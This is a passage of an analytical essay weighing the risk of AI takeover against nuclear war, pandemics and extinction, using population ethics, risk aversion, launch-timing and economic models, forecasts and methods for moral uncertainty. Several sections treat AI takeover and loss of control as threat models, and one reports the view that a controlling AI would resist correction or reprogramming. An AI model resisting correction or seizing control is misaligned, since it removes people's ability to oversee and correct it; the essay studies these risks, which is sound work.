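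Others reject the decision theory itself. Sheila might also have a second trip to plan, on which she would see 49 species for certain at one reserve. At another, she would see 100 in exactly the cases where she would see none at the first trip's risky reserve, and none otherwise. Playing safe on both trips gives her 98 species, while taking both risks gives her 100 for certain. Pettigrew replies that a cautious person who knew about both choices in advance would see this and take both risks, and that someone who didn't know about the second choice made no mistake.

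### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should act as if they did. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five of the climbers would accept the risk and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could seriously harm others, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so a choice made on their behalf should be cautious.

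Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. They argue that the leader should turn back because people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent, whatever the average attitude to risk. They also raise a version of the non-identity problem. A couple can have a child now or wait and have a different child. The first child might be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be fairly content, and would grow up to love risk. If the couple must follow the attitude to risk of the child they have, they should have had the other child in either case.

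In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) finds a problem even when the same people exist either way. Two people can each have a wellbeing of 5, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. With an n of 2, each values the toss at only 2.75, so both reject it. But the toss is certain to raise their total from 10 to 11, so someone who pooled their attitudes to risk and applied them to the total, as Pettigrew does, would have to accept it, which hardly respects what either person wants. Mogensen considers ranking the options by each person's own assessment instead, but argues that this can conflict with producing the best outcome and that it fails when different choices would create different people.

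These objections seem to defeat the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of the future. Pettigrew's simpler argument still applies to anyone who is averse to risk and shares his estimates. He is undecided about what to conclude, since many people will take the result as a reason to reject the moral theory behind it.

### The case that the future is good in expectation

The most direct reply to all these arguments is that good futures are much more likely than terrible ones. Almost everyone would rather be happy than miserable, and many people also want others to be happy. Very few want to create as much misery as possible. Average wellbeing has risen greatly over the past thousand years, and Pettigrew grants that the trend might continue. DiGiovanni, who wants more work on s-risks, thinks the worst of them are much less likely than human extinction.

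MacAskill gives suffering up to ten times the weight of happiness and still suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing suffering risks. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things far more often than they create bad ones. He also notes that some researchers who study these risks now doubt that they can tell which actions would help.

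Good intentions protect better against deliberate cruelty than against suffering as a side effect. Factory farming is painful even though hardly anybody wanted it to be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation, but *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* responds that it could be bad, depending partly on how humanity would go extinct.

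Another reply is that if humanity survives, people can learn more about what matters and change course, whereas extinction is final. DiGiovanni answers that the futures with the most suffering tend to be those in which humane people have lost control, so they couldn't change course when it was most needed. Groups that had settled distant stars would also find it hard to coordinate. These objections weaken the argument for survival under AI rule more than the argument for survival under a cautious human government.

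### Why suffering-focused writers oppose causing extinction

Few people who give priority to suffering conclude that anyone should try to end humanity. Tomasik says people should never support catastrophes, even if they came to believe the long-term effects would be good. He argues that nearly everyone else cares deeply about preventing such disasters, and that acting so violently against their wishes would be wrong-headed and self-defeating. He recommends looking for improvements that people with different values can all accept. But he declines to support shelters that would help humanity recover after a disaster, because they would not prevent the disorder and might preserve a civilisation that later spread suffering.

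An attempt to cause extinction could also lead to the future it was supposed to prevent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that voluntary extinction would require every person on Earth to stop having children, with no accidental pregnancies. Other methods, such as engineered diseases, a world war or dangerous AI, might leave survivors in a poorer and more hostile world, or under the control of a machine. Even a successful attempt would do nothing for wild animals and would leave nobody to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe.

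That last point produces an odd result for Pettigrew's argument. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, one of them ours, with a 70% chance that both civilisations will become utopias and a 30% chance that both will become hells. Humanity considers this gamble too risky. It can end itself now, or wait for a 50% chance of also being able to stop civilisation from arising on the other planet. With an n of 2, the risk-averse choice is to die out at once, even though waiting could remove the gamble on both planets. A concern for suffering would be a reason to wait.

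For people who mainly want to avoid a miserable future, it is better to reduce the chance that survival goes badly than to reduce the chance of survival. If two policies make a miserable future less likely by the same amount, but one makes a good future more likely and the other makes extinction more likely, the first is better however averse to risk someone is. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, also favours targeted work that doesn't involve extinction, because people with almost any moral view can agree that less suffering is better if nothing else changes.

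There are also options between causing extinction and prioritizing its prevention. Knutsson (2022) argues that people who think extinction would be less bad than continued existence may permissibly take many moderate steps that affect its likelihood, such as spending money on preventing terrible suffering instead of on settling space.

For AI, DiGiovanni suggests, among other things, designing systems that are less prone to destructive conflict and less likely to end in a near miss. Such work can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help prevent a takeover. With v at 0.1 and s at 10, lowering the chance of vast suffering after a takeover by half a percentage point would raise the takeover value by about 0.05, as much as making the mild outcome 50% better.

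## Combining the outcomes in one net-risk calculation

With a weight for each outcome, the invented example from the beginning can be finished. Without advanced AI, there was a 10% chance of a recoverable war and a 1% chance of extinction with no successor. AI lowered those chances to 2% and 0.2% but brought a 5% chance of takeover. If r is the recovery factor and V the takeover value, AI reduces the total expected loss when

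5% × (1 − V) < 8% × (1 − r) + 0.8%

The left side is the expected loss from takeovers, and the right side is the expected loss AI prevents by lowering the risk of war by eight percentage points and the risk of extinction by 0.8 points. When r is 0.9, the right side is 1.6%, so the two sides are equal if the outcome of a takeover has a value of 0.68. If a takeover would leave nothing of value, they are equal only if the chance of one is 1.6% instead of 5%.

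| Recovery factor | Takeover value | Expected loss without AI | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2% | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 2% | 4.15% |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.7, except for one takeover in ten worth −10 | 2% | 7.25% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 4% | 4.55% |
| Deaths only | War and takeover each kill half of all people | 6% | 3.7% |

Recovery factors of 0.9 and 0.7 are both reasonable for a war that brings down civilisation (see "How much of the future survives a nuclear war"). At 0.7, the break-even takeover value falls to 0.36. The takeover value is far less certain, since the guesses under "How much value an AI-controlled future would hold" range from almost 0 to about 1.

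If one takeover in ten ends in vast suffering, the average value of a takeover falls from 0.7 to −0.37. But futures of vast suffering can also occur under human control, as "When suffering risks reverse the ranking" explains, so they belong on both sides of the comparison. The value of 1 for the expected human future already averages over them. They need a separate entry only if AI makes them more or less likely.

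Such an entry can be large. Replacing a future worth 1 with one worth −10 loses 11, so an extra half a percentage point of probability adds 5.5 percentage points to the expected loss. If the extra probability came from obedient AI giving a cruel ruler new powers, the added loss would count against AI. If a world without AI were more likely to end that way, perhaps after a war that left its survivors distrustful, the added loss would count in AI's favour and reverse the result in the first row of the table. The comparison is therefore incomplete if it includes vast suffering only under takeover.

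Counting only deaths, AI comes out ahead unless a takeover kills more than 96% of people.

### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

The example doesn't specify a period, which matters because the risks depend on time in different ways. Nuclear war is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the weapons and rivalries last. In the example, takeover is a transition risk, which humanity runs once, when it builds the technology.

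Suppose the figures without AI are for one century and the same risks recur in every century. Leaving wars aside, a 1% risk of extinction per century gives humanity an expected 99 more centuries, and a 0.2% risk gives it 499. Even if a takeover leaves nothing of value, launching AI is then better than never launching it unless the chance of takeover exceeds 80%. The limit in the single-period version was 1.6%.

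But people who can launch AI now can usually also launch it later, after more safety research. Binder compares these options in the timing model mentioned earlier, assuming that a failed launch kills everyone, that all successes are equally good, and that extinction is the only background risk that counts. If S is the chance that humanity survives until the launch and p is the chance that the launch succeeds, the chance of a good future is S × p.

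Another year of waiting lowers S by a fraction λ, the yearly background risk, but raises p. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

(yearly rise in p) / p > λ

If the AI risk, q = 1 − p, falls at a constant rate g, the yearly rise in p is g × q. Substituting this and rearranging shows that humanity should wait while

q > λ/(λ + g)

and launch once q has fallen to that level. Binder's result has the same form as the rule for launch dates in Bostrom's 2026 model, but with the risk to humanity in place of each person's yearly risk of dying.

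The calculation can easily include recoverable wars, by making λ the yearly expected loss of long-term value from everything except AI, and takeovers that leave some value, by dividing the limit on q by 1 − V. If the 2% loss in the invented example is spread evenly over a century, λ is 0.02% a year. The table gives the risk at which to launch if a takeover leaves nothing of value.

| Yearly background loss | AI risk falls by 1% a year | AI risk falls by 10% a year |
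|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |

At a 10% yearly improvement, people in the invented example should wait about 31 years, until the takeover risk has fallen from 5% to 0.2%. If takeovers were worth half as much as the expected human future, they should wait about 24 years, until the risk has fallen to 0.4%. So a launch can be decades too early even if launching would be better than never launching at a risk of 80%. Waiting makes sense only while safety research keeps lowering the risk.

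Binder also points out that a government may face more danger than humanity does. A government that fears being destroyed in a war might act as if the background risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, and launch once the risk of launching falls to 9%, when humanity should wait until it falls to 0.9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could make things worse, because that government might then decide to launch.

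AI, too, poses both a transition risk and an ongoing one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of operating a model of a given ability, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the danger from operating models and leaves the danger from advancing unchanged. A pause helps only if researchers use the time to make later models safer, by enough to outweigh the danger from the models already running.

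Gan's numerical scenario starts from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the chance of irreversibly losing control at 75% over 18 months of full-speed development, and at 40% if a year's pause comes first. Fitted to these figures, Gan's model implies that a month of safety research at the start removes about 8% of all later risk, while running the current AI system for a month carries a risk of only about 0.2%. If the developer moved its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause, the chance of losing control would fall from 75% to 15%. A pause that began after month 16 would raise the total risk, because the AI systems in use would already be dangerous and little development would remain.

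Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so these results are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. But if those judgements are roughly right, nuclear war hardly affects the timing. Assuming a takeover leaves nothing of value, the monthly risk from the first model in Gan's scenario is about 140 times the monthly background loss in the invented example.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

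A sum over catastrophes leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and better medicine. The economist Charles Jones weighed these benefits against the risk of extinction in a paper published in 2024. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction that a society should accept in return for faster growth.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with γ, the coefficient of risk aversion. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but if γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly what Americans' choices about safety imply. On that scale, if γ is 2, the average American is already six-sevenths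 of the way to the ceiling.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Someone near the ceiling would gain little even from infinite wealth, but a great deal from living for 200 years instead of 100. Medicine therefore matters more than growth, as in Bostrom's model.

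With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, reduces the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation. In a simpler version without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the steady population and justifies a 50% chance of extinction. If land or energy limited the population instead, longer lives would mean fewer births, and most of that benefit would disappear.

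Jones includes only one kind of catastrophe, in which everybody dies. He acknowledges that his method treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would reject this. He doesn't separately model a recoverable war or a takeover that spares people, so his thresholds can't be compared directly with estimates of takeover risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cover more outcomes, but give several of them the same score. They use "takeover" for any AI that takes over the important decisions, including a benevolent one, and argue that explosive growth requires this because human decisions would be too slow. Doom follows if the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, or if they are good at first but go wrong later and the AI resists correction. If takeover were certain and each failure had a 30%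 chance, the chance of doom would be

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%

Doom here means either extinction or permanent disempowerment. Counting both as worth nothing sets the takeover value to 0 and leaves out the value of survivors' lives.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest chance of immediate doom that society should accept if growth rises to 30% a year and people discount the future at 3%. The limit is 45% when risk aversion is 1 and about one in 100,000 when it is 2. Jones's limit was several per cent with a risk aversion of 2, so risk aversion alone can't explain why Growiec and Prettner's is so low.

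The difference comes largely from the starting point. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, where life has zero value in their model. With risk aversion at 2, people have already reached 99.998% of the highest possible wellbeing, so AI can add almost nothing. Few people would describe their lives that way, which makes the one-in-100,000 figure a weak argument against building AI. Their broader conclusion, that society should spend far more on AI safety, doesn't depend on that figure. Even with risk aversion at 1, they calculate that people should give up about seven-eighths of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

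### If AI successors have value

Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that an AI that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own and might settle the stars. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", terrible for the eight billion people alive but not a loss of the whole future. The usual longtermist case for delaying AI is that extinction would prevent perhaps 10²³ future lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs billions of lives today. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that leaves the Earth lifeless, but not for AI.

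The decision would then depend on how many living people delay would save and how many it would kill. Barnett would accept a year's delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the population. If AI would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. One commenter objected that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval, so most of the early deaths would happen anyway.

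Denkenberger, whose survey on industrial collapse appeared earlier, replied that the long-term future can be left out of the calculation only if AI and humans would create almost exactly the same amount of value. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only delay the loss of human control, and that such a delay is brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger responded that even if humans were 99% certain to lose control eventually, the 1% chance of keeping it would involve an enormous future.

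The arithmetic supports Denkenberger's position. Suppose a takeover would reduce the value of the future by 20%, and preventing one had only a one in a million chance of keeping humans in control permanently. With 10²³ lives at stake, prevention would still be worth 2 × 10¹⁶ lives, over two million times the present population.

Barnett's conclusion therefore needs a stronger premise than that a successor would exist. One such premise is that an AI's future would be as good as a human one on average, so nobody could tell which to prefer. In the invented example, a takeover value of 1 would make the expected loss 0.4% with AI and 2% without it. Another premise is that consequences so far in the future deserve very little weight. Barnett relies on both, arguing that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. But the same doubt applies to the good that an AI civilisation might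 do.

Other respondents questioned whether there would be a successor at all. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might misuse AI to make a disease that killed everyone before machines could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail and the AI would stop. This outcome counts as extinction with no successor, although AI caused it. Dylan Richardson guessed there was a 50% chance that AI minds would have only brief, separate episodes of experience, and so would not build a civilisation.

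Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer, since aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use rather than through pauses. This argument is fair for ordinary faults in AI systems but less convincing for takeover, because people learned from air crashes by investigating them and changing the next aircraft. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI in control of the important decisions would not let anyone reprogram it, so there would be no second attempt.

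### Forecasts of different outcomes

A real estimate should replace the invented 5% chance of takeover, but published forecasts often measure something else, and the clearest ones are about mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that considered disasters killing more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

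*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents a 2022 tournament in which the institute had asked superforecasters and subject experts similar questions. In a separate forecast reported by Growiec and Prettner, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%, with AI accounting for about eight of those percentage points.

A widely cited 2023 survey of AI researchers combined extinction with loss of control by asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts. The AI Futures Project's estimate in Gan's scenario covers only loss of control.

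| Forecasters | What they were forecasting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% by 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.7% by 2050, 2.1% by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 5% by 2050, 12% by 2100 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | About 8% by 2100 |
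| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of control | 75% at full speed |

Different definitions can't explain all the disagreement. Anything that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of people, so the chance of extinction should be lower than the chance of mass death. Yet the Metaculus forecast for extinction is nearly four times the superforecasters' figure for mass death. The forecasts came from different years, but these groups also disagree about AI.

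Their record so far doesn't show whom to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by leading AI models. Models now come close to superforecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody can yet check either group's forecasts for 2100.

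The choice between a median and a mean can matter as much as the choice of forecasters. Someone who thinks each AI researcher in the survey is equally likely to be right should use the mean of 16.2%, which is more than three times the median. An expected loss depends on how high the highest answers are, which the median does not reflect.

None of the mass-death forecasts can be entered directly in the takeover row, because they leave out takeovers that kill few people and may include disasters in which people use AI to kill millions without any AI taking control. If every catastrophe in the panel's 2% were a takeover, and only half of takeovers killed more than 10% of people, the chance of takeover would be 4%. The researchers' combined question is easier to use on the long-term value scale, where extinction and disempowerment by AI both count as takeover, but it is a poor guide to the number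 of deaths.

News reports and lists of estimates often blur these categories. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its dashboard describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, but his warning, quoted earlier, was broader. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 11 well-known people together, ranging from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that the definition of "doom" varies, so their average would have no definite meaning.

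### Which other risks AI would lower

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, a 1.8% chance that disease would, and a 0.05% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid would. These add up to 5.85%, compared with 2.13% for AI.

With a recovery factor of 0.9, the other dangers would destroy about 0.6% of long-term value, ignoring their small chances of causing extinction. If the 2.13% consisted entirely of takeovers, the takeover value would have to be at least 0.73 for AI to break even, assuming AI removed every other danger. But if only deaths matter and all these catastrophes are equally deadly, AI would break even by removing 36% of the other dangers. With the AI experts' 12% in place of 2.13%, AI would also fail to break even on deaths.

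The pattern is the same as in the invented example, but the calculation has a serious flaw. The forecasters were describing the world they expected, in which people develop AI. Their 4% estimate for nuclear war already allows for any wars they thought AI would prevent or cause. A proper comparison needs two forecasts for each danger, one with advanced AI and one without it.

Growiec and Prettner list ways AI might lower the background risks, such as designing vaccines and antidotes, enforcing nuclear disarmament and helping people settle other planets. They also note that it might design deadly pathogens or make nuclear escalation more likely, and they don't think anyone can say in advance which effect would be larger. Either way, they consider the risk from misaligned AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than the risks it could remove. This is too strong as a general claim because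 they count only disasters that would kill everyone. If a recoverable war also destroys some long-term value, AI could prevent more loss than they count.

The harmful effects may also come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some dangers will arrive before superintelligence can help with them, and that some solutions need to start well in advance. A system could help a skilled biologist design a pathogen without being able to govern the world's laboratories. An attacker may need only one release, while defenders using the same system would still need trials, factories and willing patients for a new vaccine.

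Military AI involves a similar problem. Growiec and Prettner argue that armies have a strong incentive to remove people from decisions, because human approval slows weapons down and drones that need no operator are immune to jamming. They cite reports that the search for targets in Gaza in 2024 already ran partly without human supervision. This isn't evidence that nuclear war has become more likely, but faster decisions leave leaders less time to discover that an alarm is false, and the race for AI could give a country a reason to attack, as described earlier. Cyberattacks would probably matter here mainly because of what they set off, for example if one disabled a nuclear power's warning systems during a crisis.

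Adding such effects makes the invented example less favourable to AI. Suppose the years before superintelligence add three percentage points to the risk of war, so that the total with AI is 5% instead of 2%. The break-even takeover value then rises from 0.68 to 0.74. If AI-designed diseases also add half a percentage point to the risk of extinction with no successor, the break-even value rises to 0.84. The smaller increase in extinction risk has more effect than the larger increase in war risk because a war would leave most of the future's value intact.

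### Counting each disaster once

When AI affects several risks, the same event can easily appear in more than one row. A pandemic caused by an AI-designed disease could appear under both engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes, and also under takeover if a misaligned AI released the disease to seize power. A nuclear war over control of AI could count both as a war and as an AI catastrophe.

A workable rule is to sort disasters by their outcome, regardless of who or what caused them. A disease, for example, is a recoverable catastrophe if it leaves human survivors in charge, extinction if it leaves no people and no working machines, and a takeover if it leaves an AI in control. The probability of each outcome should then be the total from all causes, and the benefit or harm of AI is the difference between the totals with and without it.

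The result can depend on what "without it" means. Suppose that takeover risk falls by 5% a year, from 5% for a launch now to 3% for a launch in ten years. During those ten years, people face a tenth of the century's 10% risk of war and 1% risk of extinction. After the launch, they face the lower risks for the remaining 90 years.

| Choice | Expected loss if a takeover is worth nothing | Expected loss if a takeover is worth 0.7 |
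|---|---|---|
| Build AI now | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Build AI in ten years | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Never build AI | 2% | 2% |

If a takeover is worth 0.7, waiting ten years is better than building AI now or never building it. Building now is slightly better than never building, so someone who compared only those two options would go ahead. The table leaves out deaths from old age during the wait, which are the main harm from delay in Bostrom's 2026 model.

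If a single company or country stops developing AI, a rival may build it instead. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. If the leader stopped for ten years and nobody else did, the world would still get advanced AI about a year later, from a different developer. If that developer were less careful and ran a 7% risk of takeover, the expected loss would be about 7.4%, counting a takeover as worth nothing, compared with 5.4% if the leader had gone ahead.

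## Choosing when the weights are uncertain or incomparable

Better forecasts might show how likely an AI takeover is, but they can't show how much people who may never exist should count. Someone who has considered all the arguments may still be torn between moral views that lead to opposite choices.

In an invented example, a government can abstain from building advanced AI and face a 10% chance of a recoverable war, or build it and face a 2% chance of an AI takeover. Either catastrophe would kill half of all people. The recovery factor is 0.9, so a war would destroy 10% of long-term value in expectation, while a takeover would destroy all of it. If only deaths count, the government should build, because the expected loss is 1% of humanity if it builds and 5% if it abstains. If only long-term value counts, it should abstain, because the expected loss is 1% if it abstains and 2% if it builds.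 The government's adviser is 52% confident in the deaths-only view and 48% confident in the long-term view.

### Averaging across moral views

The most popular proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The adviser scores each option on each moral view, multiplies each score by her confidence in that view, and adds up the results for each option.

This is easy when the views share a unit, as the total view and critical-level views do. In the earlier example of a billion future people at a wellbeing of 8, the total view gives a value of 8 billion and a critical level of 10 gives −2 billion. Someone with 70% confidence in the total view and 30% in the critical-level view would value them at 5 billion, as if the critical level were 3. Mogensen points out that this kind of uncertainty lowers the value of humanity's survival, because no plausible view sets the critical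 level below zero to balance the positive ones.

The adviser needs an exchange rate to average her two views, because one counts the 4% of humanity that building saves in expectation and the other counts the extra 1% of long-term value it loses. She could set the rate by picking an outcome that both views should treat as equally bad, but the answer depends on which outcome she picks. If she picks extinction, she should build if she is more than 20% confident in the deaths-only view. If she picks the death of one person today, and the future would hold 10¹⁴ people, building saves 320 million lives on the first view and loses the equivalent of a trillion on the second. She should then not build unless she is more than 99.97% confident that only deaths count.

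In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord describe the same problem for average and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism decides nearly every real choice if the two theories are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, while average utilitarianism does if they are scaled to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

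Their alternative is to give every view's scores the same spread. Ted Lockhart proposed making the *range* from the best option to the worst equal on every view. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to equalise the *variance*, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The two methods can give different results when there are more than two options. Suppose the government could also run a small military AI programme that barely reduces the risk of war.

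| Option | Chance of war | Chance of takeover | Loss if only deaths count | Loss of long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 10% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Build | 0% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Small programme | 9.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 1.45% |

The scores span 4 points on the deaths-only view and 1 point on the long-term view. If the adviser matches the views on range, building's advantage on the deaths-only view equals abstaining's advantage on the long-term view, so she should build, because she has 52% confidence in the deaths-only view. If she matches them on variance instead, she divides each advantage by that view's standard deviation, which is 1.89 on the deaths-only view and 0.41 on the long-term view. Building is then ahead by 4/1.89, or 2.12 standard deviations, on the deaths-only view, and abstaining is ahead by 1/0.41, or 2.45, on the long-term view. Multiplied by her confidence in each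 view, these come to 1.10 and 1.17, so she should abstain.

| How the views are matched | Confidence in the deaths-only view needed to build | Choice at 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is equally bad | 20% | Build |
| Equal range | 50% | Build |
| Equal variance | 54% | Abstain |
| One death today is equally bad | 99.97% | Abstain |

Matching theories by range or by variance gives similar results here, but the results can differ enormously. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a view that forbids all lying and treats most other acts as equally permissible. Matching the two views by range makes a lie as bad as those ten billion lives of agony, so she may not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

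Their case for variance is that views in which someone is equally confident should have equal influence. A view that scored every option the same would have no influence, so they measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. On the ordinary definition of distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. A sceptic can answer that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that some theories imply higher stakes than others.

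The variance method's result also depends on the small programme, which nobody should choose because it loses more long-term value than abstaining and saves no lives. Without it, the method would lead the adviser to build. She could measure the spread only among options that are not inferior in this way, but only two would remain, and Mogensen notes that with two options this kind of matching makes the stakes equal on every view. She would then always follow the view she has more confidence in, even if the choice is trivial on that view and momentous on the other.

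Measuring the spread across every choice a person might ever face would allow for such differences, but nobody knows how to calculate that spread. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors accept this drawback, partly because measuring the spread separately for each decision can lead people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Mogensen says that a later book by MacAskill and others, *Moral Uncertainty*, recommends measuring it separately for each decision because people can do so in practice.

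### Votes and bargains

The adviser could avoid exchange rates by following the view she finds most plausible. She has 52% confidence in the deaths-only view, so she should build. But if she splits that view into one version that counts lives and another that counts life-years, with 26% confidence in each, the long-term view becomes the most plausible and she should abstain, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

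She could instead hold a vote among the views. Under the *Borda rule*, each view gives an option one point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie, and she weights those points by her confidence in that view. With only two options, building beats abstaining by 0.52 to 0.48. If the small programme is added, abstaining beats building by 1.22 to 1.04, because it gains points for beating the small programme, which no view favours.

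Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following a favourite theory can lead someone to make a series of choices that are worse in expectation, on every view they find at all plausible, than the opposite choices would have been. He argues that the Borda rule and variance matching have the same defect.

Bargaining uses more information than a vote, because it takes account of how much better one option is than another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a negotiator for each moral view and apply a standard solution by the mathematician John Nash. For the adviser, the best option is the one with the largest value of

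(gain on the deaths-only view)^0.52 × (gain on the long-term view)^0.48

Each gain is the improvement over a *disagreement point*, the result if the negotiators fail to agree. The method needs no exchange rate between the views' units, because changing one view's unit multiplies every option's product by the same number and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

If the disagreement point is the worse of the two options on each view, the solution to the choice between building and abstaining is a lottery with a 52% chance of building. A compromise, such as a slower launch that leaves a 3% chance of war and a 1% chance of takeover, can do much better. It would achieve 75% of the possible gain on the deaths-only view and 70% on the long-term view, for a weighted product of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the lottery. The slower launch remains the solution for anyone whose confidence in the deaths-only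 view is between 30% and 75%.

The disagreement point is hard to justify, since moral theories don't really negotiate and nothing would happen if they failed to agree, but it can decide the result. If failure to agree means carrying on without AI, the negotiator for the long-term view will veto every alternative, including the slower launch, because it already has the best available outcome.

Under a bargaining approach to moral uncertainty, the answer can also depend on whether someone treats decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing extinction. If she treats the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each, including the one about killing. If she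 treats them together, she should let the two die and fund extinction prevention, because each view then determines the choice that matters more under that view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one form of averaging, though it is somewhat better at preventing a view with tiny credence and huge stakes from determining every choice.

### Outcomes that have no ranking

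All these methods assume that each view ranks the options, but some views don't. The procreation asymmetry, for example, implies that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome uses the term *neutral range* for the levels of wellbeing at which adding a person is neutral.

If adding a person makes a world neither better nor worse, whether her wellbeing is 3 or 5, then the worlds with and without her must be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If both worlds with her were exactly as good as the world without her, they would be as good as each other, but she is better off at 5.

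*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* describes a method that calculates each outcome's critical-level total at every level in such a range. Under this method, one outcome is at least as good as another only if its total is at least as high at every level.

In the government's choice, suppose the long-term losses consist entirely of future people who never live, out of 10¹⁴ who would each have a wellbeing of 8. Abstaining then means a trillion more future people in expectation, while building saves 320 million people now alive. Suppose also that the neutral range runs from 0 to 10. The extra people add 8 trillion to the value of abstaining if the critical level is 0, which makes abstaining better, but subtract 2 trillion if it is 10, which makes building better. Neither option is therefore better overall, and the net-risk question has no answer.

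Any small improvement would break a tie, but here building would still not be better even if it saved all eight billion people now alive. If the range ran only from 0 to 5, however, each extra person would add at least 3, and abstaining would be better. The comparison fails to give an answer only if the range includes the wellbeing that future people would have.

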